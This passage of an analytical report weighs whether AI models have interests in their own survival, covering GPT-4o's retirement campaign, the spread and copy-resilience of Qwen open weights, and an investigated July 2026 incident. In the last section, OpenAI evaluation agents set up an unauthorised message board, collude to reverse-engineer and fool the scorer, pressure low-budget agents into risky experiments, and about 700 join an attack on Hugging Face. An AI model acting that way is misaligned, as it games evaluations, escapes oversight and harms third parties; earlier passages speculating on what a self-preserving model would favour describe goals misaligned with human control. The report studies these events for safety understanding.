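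The API versions have lasted longer. On *Deprecations*, its page on retirements for developers, OpenAI gave six months' notice that the first version, dated 13 May 2024, would shut down on 23 October 2026. On 14 October it gave three months' notice that the last two dated versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Its developer forum has a thread complaining that the shutdown came without the required notice. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, set an earlier date for ending standard service of two versions.

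None of these dated versions is quite the model that ChatGPT users lost. Wu points out that the newest is from November 2024 and that OpenAI never offered a fixed version of the later GPT-4o. Developers could use that later model only through a name that always pointed to the current version, and OpenAI ended that access on 17 February 2026.

### Who keeps the weights

At first, few campaigners asked for the weights. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Among the posts that made a demand, 42% were for OpenAI to restore or maintain access, and fewer than 4% were for long-term preservation or a way to run GPT-4o independently. These shares are rough because Wu has not yet compared GPT-4o mini's sorting of demands with a human's, but there is a similar gap between petitions. By 11 October 2026, 23,930 people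 had signed a petition for OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, while 472 had signed another, from February, for it to release the weights for non-commercial research, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* ("Eight months after its retirement, the campaign to save GPT-4o is somehow still going", 2026).

Most users could probably do little with a file of GPT-4o's weights. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* gives an estimate of 200 to 500 billion weights. If that is right, running the model could take hardware about as expensive as Llama 3.1 405B's, far more than most users could afford. Someone else would have to host the model, and its users would depend on that host.

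According to QbitAI, the campaigners asked for less as their options ran out. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, or at least to promise not to delete them. On 7 October a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. The proposal does not ask for the training data, training methods or internal tools, and it would not require OpenAI to keep the model running. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o as outdated while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

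The coalition argues for release by citing OpenAI's own safety assessment from August 2024, which rated the model a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. Those ratings are relevant, but they don't cover emotional harm, which is the subject of much of the dispute about GPT-4o. OpenAI fixed the April update within days because it held the only copies, and it couldn't have done the same for weights on other people's machines.

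OpenAI had not replied to the campaigners by the time QbitAI's article appeared. Its retirement policy covers notice periods and replacements but does not commit it to keeping weights, whereas Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases. OpenAI has come closest to such a promise with GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, Lify asked OpenAI to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after retirement.

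OpenAI probably doesn't delete a model's weights as soon as it retires the model. It tells developers that they may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, which requires the weights. But it could change this practice without telling anyone, and GPT-4o's former users would have no way to find out.

### What the users' loyalty bought

The campaign won GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT. It also influenced later models, since OpenAI says users' feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This influence was a gain for GPT-4o if warmer successors would also advance its goals. But if its goals required GPT-4o itself to keep running, the influence made things worse, because OpenAI then cited the improvements as a reason for retiring it.

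A system in GPT-4o's position would have a stake in particular people, the subscribers who would complain or cancel if it were withdrawn. It would have gained from control shifting from OpenAI to those users, whereas the argument from shutdown implies that it should want humans out of control altogether. The model also had opponents inside OpenAI. In November 2025 a member of the company's technical staff, who posts as roon, called it insufficiently aligned and added "I hope it dies soon". It is also doubtful that GPT-5, which replaced it in August, would have been an ally.

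Users can also move their loyalty to a competitor. Sources mentions Brandie, a teacher in Texas who used GPT-4o as a companion called Daniel. She transferred Daniel's memories to Claude, cancelled her $20 monthly subscription and paid $130 for Anthropic's most expensive plan. Part of the persona survived, but the transfer did not help preserve GPT-4o's weights, and the money went to the owner of a rival model.

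A more serious problem with treating attachment as protection is that the attachment may harm the people who feel it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that a critic named Terre argued the campaign was itself evidence of danger. He believed that training had made the model prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce their delusions, and that it had become so good at catering to people that it shaped their behaviour in ways that hindered its retirement.

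This could happen without the model planning anything. Training that rewards answers people like tends to produce a model people like, and some of them will then defend it. The April update is decent evidence for the first part, since OpenAI did train on users' approval and the result was bad for some of them. The campaign is much weaker evidence that the attachment was harmful, because people also fight to keep things that are good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on AI companions supports reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That may describe many posts, but it doesn't fit the people in Lai's sample who had built their work around the model very well.

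In February 2026 OpenAI faced 13 consolidated lawsuits, some alleging that GPT-4o had isolated users, reinforced delusions and, in the worst cases, encouraged suicidal people. Courts have yet to test these claims, though OpenAI had already conceded, in a statement Willison quoted, that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Altman thought that most users could tell reality from role-play but that a small percentage could not.

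Users reply that critics leave out the people GPT-4o helped. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says that it talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. *Open Source GPT-4o* describes the model as assistive technology for neurodivergent people and argues that American disability law should recognise it as such. About 13% of the posts in which Wu found a demand objected to the stigma against these users, including being called addicted or delusional. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave them some support when she called the blanket assumption that attachment to AI is harmful "a very privileged position", usually held by people with plenty of human support.

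The lawsuits and testimonials aren't enough to establish how often GPT-4o helped or harmed the people who relied on it. But concern about harm had already changed how OpenAI treated the model. OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. It also switched sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o, including some of the exchanges in which people grew attached to it. OpenAI did not give harm as a reason for retiring the model in February, so it is unclear how much this concern contributed to that decision.

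## Qwen: an open-weight family copied and altered by anyone

Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, as the campaigners asked OpenAI to do with GPT-4o. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and run them without Alibaba's help or knowledge. By March 2026 Hugging Face had recorded 942 million downloads of Qwen models (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). Meta's Llama, the next most downloaded family, had 476 million. Most people who run Qwen on their own machines wouldn't notice if Alibaba deleted all its own copies.

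### What happens to the weights after release

Qwen is a large family rather than a single model. The Qwen3 generation alone has 66 models, and the small ones get most of the downloads. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it unchanged, but there are four common ways to alter it:

- Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. The file shrinks, and the model usually becomes slightly less accurate.
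- Fine-tuning trains the model further, for example on a company's customer service records, and changes the weights themselves.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.

People often upload their altered models to Hugging Face, where others can alter them again. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the links that uploaders record between models to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. One fairly small tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children, 13 quantized and five fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

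Qwen has become by far the most common base for new derivatives of language models. Lambert and Brand found that its share of them rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only converted to run on home computers. The fall in Llama's share doesn't show that people stopped adapting it, because the whole field was growing very fast. Downloads of American models roughly quadrupled in the year to March 2026.

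Many people download models from someone other than the original developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models less than a year old, more than 22% of downloads came from three groups that mostly repackage other people's models to run more efficiently, and 4.6% came from Qwen's own account. Qwen's share is much lower than Lambert and Brand's figures might suggest, partly because Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and included image and speech models. Lambert and Brand counted every file request, but only for language models.

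Longpre and colleagues also measured how concentrated the downloads were, using an index that sums the squares of all developers' shares. The index is 1 if one developer has every download and 0.1 if ten developers have equal shares. Concentration fell sharply after late 2022, when hobbyists began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion in large numbers. It started to rise again in 2025, as Qwen and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, together accounted for 14% of recent downloads. So many people now make models, but a growing share of those models descends from a few families.

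### How many copies anyone runs

Nobody knows how many copies of Qwen are running, and the download count could overstate or understate the number. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly without putting them to use, while a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Airbnb, the American rental platform, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. In principle, Airbnb could do all this after downloading each model once.

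Most derivatives are probably rarely used. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed about a million of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of the downloads. These little-used derivatives resemble retired Claude models, except that nobody has promised to keep them.

A model's use can fall sharply while copies of its weights remain widespread. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of the text processed by open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's top ten open models, so zero means only that no Llama model made the list. Yet by May 2026, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 alone had 152 million downloads on Hugging Face. If Llama had goals that it could pursue only while running, those downloads would be a poor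 measure of how well it was doing.

### Why many copies may share one fate

Copying protects a model's weights from being lost. If each of *n* copies has probability *p* of disappearing within some period, and the losses are independent, the probability that every copy disappears is *p*ⁿ. Even if each copy has a 90% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing all of them is about 1 in 38,000 with 100 copies and less than 1 in a billion with 200.

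The weak point is the assumption of independence. If there is also a probability *q* of some event that destroys every copy at once, the probability of total loss becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

and no number of copies can bring this below *q*.

A legal ban would be a less extreme case, because some people would ignore it. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban has a 5% chance of happening and would raise each copy's chance of disappearing from 90% to 99%. With 100 copies, the probability of losing them all is 0.05 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, which is roughly 700 times what it was without the threat of a ban. With 1,000 copies, the probability drops to about 1 in 460,000. More copies therefore still help against a ban that people can evade, especially if some are in countries that haven't adopted it.

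Reliance on one website breaks independence differently, by making *n* smaller than it looks. Some programs fetch a model from Hugging Face every time they start. A thousand such programs may produce thousands of downloads, but they all depend on the same stored file and would fail together if it vanished. Hugging Face is vulnerable to attack, and OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. The popular Qwen models would very likely survive the loss of the site because companies and individuals hold their own copies and other sites distribute them, but an obscure derivative with a dozen downloads might disappear.

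The most ordinary reason for many people to delete their copies of a model at once is the release of a better one. People who keep large files for practical reasons tend to delete them when something more useful comes out, and they all hear about it at about the same time, without having to coordinate or wish the old model any harm. A new Qwen release could therefore be a bigger threat to older Qwen models than most governments are, much as each new Claude model is part of the reason Anthropic retires an older one.

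### Surviving as a file and running

Whether somebody can run a stored copy depends mainly on memory. The number of bytes a model's weights need is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At 8 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Quantizing it to 4 bits per weight halves this to 0.5 TB.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
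|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.6 GB | 0.3 GB | A phone |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 GB | 16 GB | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 397 GB | 199 GB | Three data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| A trillion-weight model | 1,000 billion | 1 TB | 0.5 TB | Seven data-centre chips with 80 GB each |

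These are minimum figures, because a running model also needs memory for the conversation. Newer data-centre chips hold more than 80 GB, so fewer would be enough.

A pocket-sized drive can store a trillion-weight model, but a laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold only about 3% of even the 4-bit version at once. Holding all of that version in memory would take seven data-centre chips, which would cost about $175,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 405B. The 8-bit version would need thirteen, or about $325,000. Thousands of people could therefore preserve such a model, though very few of them could run it.

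As an intermediate option, a home computer could leave a model's weights on its drive and read only the ones it needs for each token. Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses only 32 billion of its weights per token, as Longpre and colleagues note. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 16 GB, so a drive reading 5 GB a second would need about three seconds per token, and a 500-token answer would take nearly half an hour. At that speed, the model would be of little use to most people, and a system with goals would achieve them extremely slowly.

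People mostly download small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had 406 million, small enough to run on almost any computer. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads. By May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads, compared with 3.8 million for Qwen3.5-397B, though the larger model was much newer.

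This divides the Qwen family by size. The small models need little beyond what an ordinary household already has. The large ones need data centres, where they compete for chips with Claude, GPT and each other. A shortage of advanced chips would be a serious problem for Qwen3.5-397B but might help Qwen3-0.6B, because more people would have to use a small model.

### How far derivatives drift from the original

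Laufer and colleagues used methods from evolutionary biology to measure how fast models change from parent to child. They treated each model's metadata, a short record of details such as its licence, languages and purpose, as if it were DNA. Models in the same family had more similar metadata than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

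Models derived from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite result, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes, while each would differ from its parent by only one. The changes must therefore tend to go in the same direction. About 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different main task. Derivatives also tended to support fewer languages, though they usually kept English. Licences generally became more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms.

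This is quite weak evidence about drift in the models themselves. A new licence doesn't change a model's weights, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while its metadata stays the same. Some of the likeness between siblings may come from the software people use to upload models, since about 30% of derivatives have descriptions that include the words "automatically generated" or something very close.

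Abilities seem to be more stable than labels. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same collection of models to measure how often people turn a text model into one that also handles images. Only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunings of text models did so, or about 0.2%. About 60% of the models that handle images have no recorded parent. Of those made by recorded fine-tuning, 94.5% had a parent that already handled images. Four Qwen models account for about 29% of the recorded fine-tunings from one image-handling model to another. People mostly use fine-tuning to specialise a model in something it can already do.

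None of these studies measured whether a derivative keeps goals similar to its parent's. That would require behavioural tests on a large sample of parent models and their derivatives. Until someone runs those tests, a shared ancestor is at best weak evidence that two derivatives would have the same goals.

Laufer and colleagues mention kin selection, the biological theory that animals make sacrifices for close relatives because relatives carry many of the same genes. They suggest that researchers could test whether relationships between models also predict cooperation and competition among them. The analogy may not hold, because wolves that help their relatives leave more wolves like themselves, whereas a Qwen derivative spreads when people choose to download it. Its closest relatives may therefore be its main competitors, since two versions of one model fine-tuned for the same job appeal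 to the same users. Derivatives do have one fairly solid interest in common, because they all need people to maintain the software that runs models with Qwen's design.

### No recall and no protection

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a bad update to GPT-4o within days. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, which would make it harder to find, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button".

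Alibaba is in the same position with Qwen. If the company decided that one of its models was dangerous or embarrassing, it could publish a warning and a replacement, but Airbnb could ignore both. No single decision could change every downloaded copy overnight, the way OpenAI's update changed GPT-4o for everyone in ChatGPT. If a Qwen model had goals worth preserving, this would give it an advantage over GPT-4o.

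But Alibaba can't protect Qwen either. Anthropic can promise that the stored weights of Claude Opus 3 will stay unchanged and that nobody outside the company will retrain them. Alibaba could promise to keep an unaltered copy of a Qwen model, but it can't control what others do with their copies. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce, citing an allegation that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use despite a licence that prohibited it. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, and people sometimes weaken them by accident while training the model for something harmless.

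An unaltered copy of any popular Qwen model will probably survive somewhere, but it might not be the version people run. If Qwen had goals, a derivative trained towards opposite ones could harm those goals more than deletion would, because a deleted model doesn't work against them. A closed model has one owner who can alter every copy at once, while a very large number of people can each alter their own copy of an open-weight model. It is hard to say which is worse for a model without knowing its goals.

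For Qwen, step 2 of the argument from shutdown holds only for individual copies. Humans also keep *n* large by downloading the files, repackaging them and paying for disks. A Qwen model with the goal of preserving its weights would therefore have good reason to favor many independent people keeping control of their own computers.

### The disputes of 2026

Governments and rival companies tried to limit the spread of open weights during 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models agree that the developer loses control but see this as an advantage, because no single company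 then decides who may use the model.

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who suspected regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain safety rules that keep competitors out. Anthropic and OpenAI would certainly gain from such rules, but that doesn't make Amodei's point wrong. Casper and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and research institutes, also say that nobody can take back open weights once they are released, and they value open models for research. It is harder to judge whether the danger justifies restricting open models, given what would be lost. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

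Part of the dispute was about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency viewed this as a form of intellectual property theft. Advocates of open models fear that a crackdown would also affect models whose developers had not done this. OpenAI, which has itself warned against distillation, said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was no argument against openness. If the accusations are true, the family trees on Hugging Face omit some models' ancestors, because uploaders list the model whose weights they started from, not the models whose outputs they trained on.

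Restrictions on open weights would probably move customers from Qwen to Claude and GPT. If the models had goals that more use would advance, Claude and GPT would therefore share an interest with the people who support restrictions, and Qwen with the people who oppose them.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had begun investigating in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The two Republican chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to "rip and replace". They argued that models would be harder to remove than equipment because a company can download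 one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They warned that removal could take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

The companies' own evidence supports part of this. IANS reports that the food delivery company DoorDash told investigators it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. DoorDash and Airbnb said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. A government therefore couldn't find these models by tracing payments to China, or switch them off by pressuring Alibaba. In terms of the earlier calculation, the copies are fairly independent of their maker but less independent of Congress, since American law could apply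 to every American company that runs one.

The chairmen want American developers to offer open models that match the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility. If those developers succeeded, the main threat to Qwen's place at Airbnb would be another open-weight model.

In July the Trivium China Podcast described Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad, just as Washington moved to restrict their entry into the United States. On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft revision of its list of controlled exports. The draft adds 40 technologies, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited items include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data.

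Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, website or app. The draft is fairly lenient on open models. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately.

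The exemption for published technology is sensible, since no final rule could recover weights that people abroad have already downloaded, such as Qwen3's. Future Qwen models could end up in a very different position. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba and other companies whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If Alibaba had to keep the weights of its next model at home, that model would depend on its owner and its government much as Claude does. The older Qwen models might then stay in use abroad for longer, because foreign users would have no newer Qwen to download.

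## OpenAI's task agents of July 2026: short runs and a shared message board

A task agent is an instance of a model that somebody starts for one task, with a compute limit and tools such as a command line and a browser. Its run lasts for hours or days, whereas a downloaded copy of Qwen can sit on a disk for decades. The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches its compute limit. The weights remain, and the same model can start another task a second later with no memory of the first.

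One of the tests OpenAI used in July 2026 to measure its models' hacking skills was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a flaw in a piece of software, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agent works in a container, a software environment that is supposed to keep it apart from other agents. Once the agent submits an answer, an automated scorer checks it and the run ends.

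In training, as with GPT-4o's April update, scores are used to adjust the model's weights, so each run slightly changes every later instance. The July runs were evaluations, in which researchers use the scores only for information and the weights stay the same. An agent in an evaluation is certain to end soon, and what it learned is lost unless it saves something outside its container. It hardly depends on any particular person, because researchers launch thousands of similar agents at once and a program marks the results.

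More than a thousand of these agents worked together, against OpenAI's intentions. The agents all had the same owner and faced the same kind of ending, so if a common vulnerability were enough to unite AI systems, they should have united easily.

### A message board for isolated agents

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in shared infrastructure. By the end of 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face,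 the site that hosts Qwen's weights. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the flaw the task names, which was a mistake in the benchmark. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

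The board began when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 posted a message asking other agents for ideas. It had spent hours on its task and concluded that nobody could do it as intended. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, one of which wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

Agents with impossible tasks could pass only by cheating, and they believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that got its answer in a forbidden way. This belief soon brought hundreds of agents together, and they put most of their effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. But OpenAI had not put any such check in place.

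The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in infrastructure or login details that might be useful later, and 21 in helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. If the labels are right, the 66 fit the thesis of instrumental convergence fairly well, since they were gathering resources before they knew what they would need them for. But the list of seven motives does not include staying in operation, which the argument from shutdown relies on most.

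### Long budgets and short ones

The agents' budgets differed greatly, and a large budget gave an agent more influence. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 set up the board, a second agent with the same task introduced itself there. It had far more budget left, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

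This successor resembled Wright's managers, who direct other people's work without owning the firm. Unlike those managers, it gave orders without an owner's backing, and it had no authority to stop another agent's run or cut its budget. Other agents often did what it asked anyway. One researcher pointed out to the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they treated an unfamiliar agent's request as an instruction.

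The agents also sometimes failed to cooperate. They posted the word HOLD when they wanted others to leave a shared file alone, but some ignored it. One agent found that somebody had changed a file despite its HOLD, and it wondered whether whoever did it was reckless or malign. Another proposed a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object. Anyone could post under any name, so although the agents were copies of one model, they needed a way to tell which copy had written a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 had published keys by the end of 13 July.

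The sharpest division was between agents with time left and agents without it. Some of the board's experiments could easily crash the agent that ran them or ruin its chance of passing. The successor told several long-running agents to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to take the risk. These recruiters could be insistent. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A noted that its "gut says don’t throw away" the remaining budget. It decided that fairness required it to go ahead, though the investigators are not certain that it did.

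Volunteering certainly harmed other agents. An agent called 53927 agreed to try something that might crash it beyond recovery, announced the test and then sent no more messages. The others waited about ten minutes before declaring the loss permanent and telling everyone not to repeat the test. The record of 53927's run stops just after the test.

### What an instance had to lose

It is tempting to conclude that these agents cared more about the group than about themselves. How much they gave up depends on how good their own prospects were. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing its task, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of *N* other agents by *d* each. If the agent gives another agent's pass a weight *w* compared with its own, it should volunteer when

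*wNd* > *p*

If the experiment would help 300 agents by one percentage point each, *Nd* is 3. An agent with a 2% chance of passing should then volunteer if *w*, how much it cares about the others relative to itself, is above 0.7%, while an agent with a 60% chance should volunteer only if *w* is above 20%.

Most of the volunteers were probably close to the first case. They had little budget left, and many believed they had already seen the answer in a way that would disqualify them. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated because ending its run would forfeit its chance, then agreed after reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Volunteering on these terms takes very little concern for others, and a recruiter looking for agents with nothing to lose would find the same volunteers however much the group's members cared about one another.

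An agent called 49903 had more at stake. It had proposed one of these experiments, a way for agents to send the board information about the scorer after their own runs were over, and several others tried it. Minutes before its own submission, 49903 put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20%, saw little to gain, and removed the experiment. One case doesn't show how agents with good prospects generally behaved, but it is more informative than cases where the agent had little to lose.

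The volunteers and 49903 don't seem to have cared much about their runs in themselves. They mostly weighed the chance of a passing score, and the run would have ended whether they passed or failed. An agent that wanted to keep existing for its own sake would have had a reason to delay submitting an acceptable answer. It is unclear whether any did, because Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at how runs ended. They searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, and self-preservation was not one of them. KAM1196A's gut feeling about its remaining budget hints at self-preservation, though it may only echo human writing.

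PHASEONE10841 still had some budget when it handed over its notes to an agent with presumably the same weights and certainly the same task. If its goal was for somebody to solve that task, the successor was as good as PHASEONE10841 itself and possibly better, so *s* in the formula for retired Claude models was at least 1. If its goal was to pass its own evaluation, it gained nothing from the handover except perhaps help later.

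The board kept a more lasting record of these agents than their containers did. Containers sometimes crashed and restarted, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier point but left its posts in place. One agent found messages that it had clearly written but could not remember writing. Others stored copies of their notes on the board as a precaution. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and began signing their messages, a habit they picked up from agents whose runs had ended. These agents had to improvise ways to preserve their notes, whereas a personal agent keeps notes between sessions because its owner arranges it.

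Chance could also disrupt the agents' plans. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone by early that morning. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why. None of the agents seem to have expected it.

### Common position or common training

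The agents' position may explain their cooperation. They were stuck on similar tasks, faced the same scorer and had nobody else to ask. Each agent passed or failed on its own task, so helping another did little to hurt its own chances. Agents competing for a single prize would have had good reason to keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned longer, as one would expect if they joined because they were stuck.

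The other explanation is training, for which the evidence is more direct. OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it did part of that training while an earlier improvised message board was in use. Its frontier models also learn to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that agents had sometimes set up their own communication channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. In one of the internal model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

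Sharing the same weights may have made it easier for the agents to cooperate once they had begun. Their messages were so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them, but other agents often understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that instances of the same model working on similar tasks start with a lot of shared context. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so identical weights were not essential, but Sol comes from the same company and learned to use similar tools. Its 5% share is weak evidence of how willing it was, because that share depends on how many of the agents OpenAI launched were Sol.

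Both explanations are probably right to some degree. Broken tasks made help useful, and training had taught the agents to look for it from other agents. Neither explanation gives much support to the argument from shutdown, which depends on systems uniting because humans have power over them, whereas these agents united against a scoring program. They might never have cooperated if the tasks had been possible, and they might have stopped if the program had started to grade them against one another.

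A few agents held back. One worked out that another agent was probably behind malicious activity on Hugging Face and decided to stay out of it. A second continued with the attack but refused on ethical grounds to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a stranger for access to a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a fourth, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed it as social engineering. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, and many of them recognised that it was outside their assigned task. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

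The high rate of participation does not show that an average agent would have joined. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found it. The investigators could not compare them with those that did, because nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received came from agents that had used the board.

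The investigators faced other limits. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of training comes from OpenAI alone. It also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the internal model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of it to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It made errors that they caught late, and they admit that it could have deliberately misled them without their noticing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions.

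### What contact does to an agent

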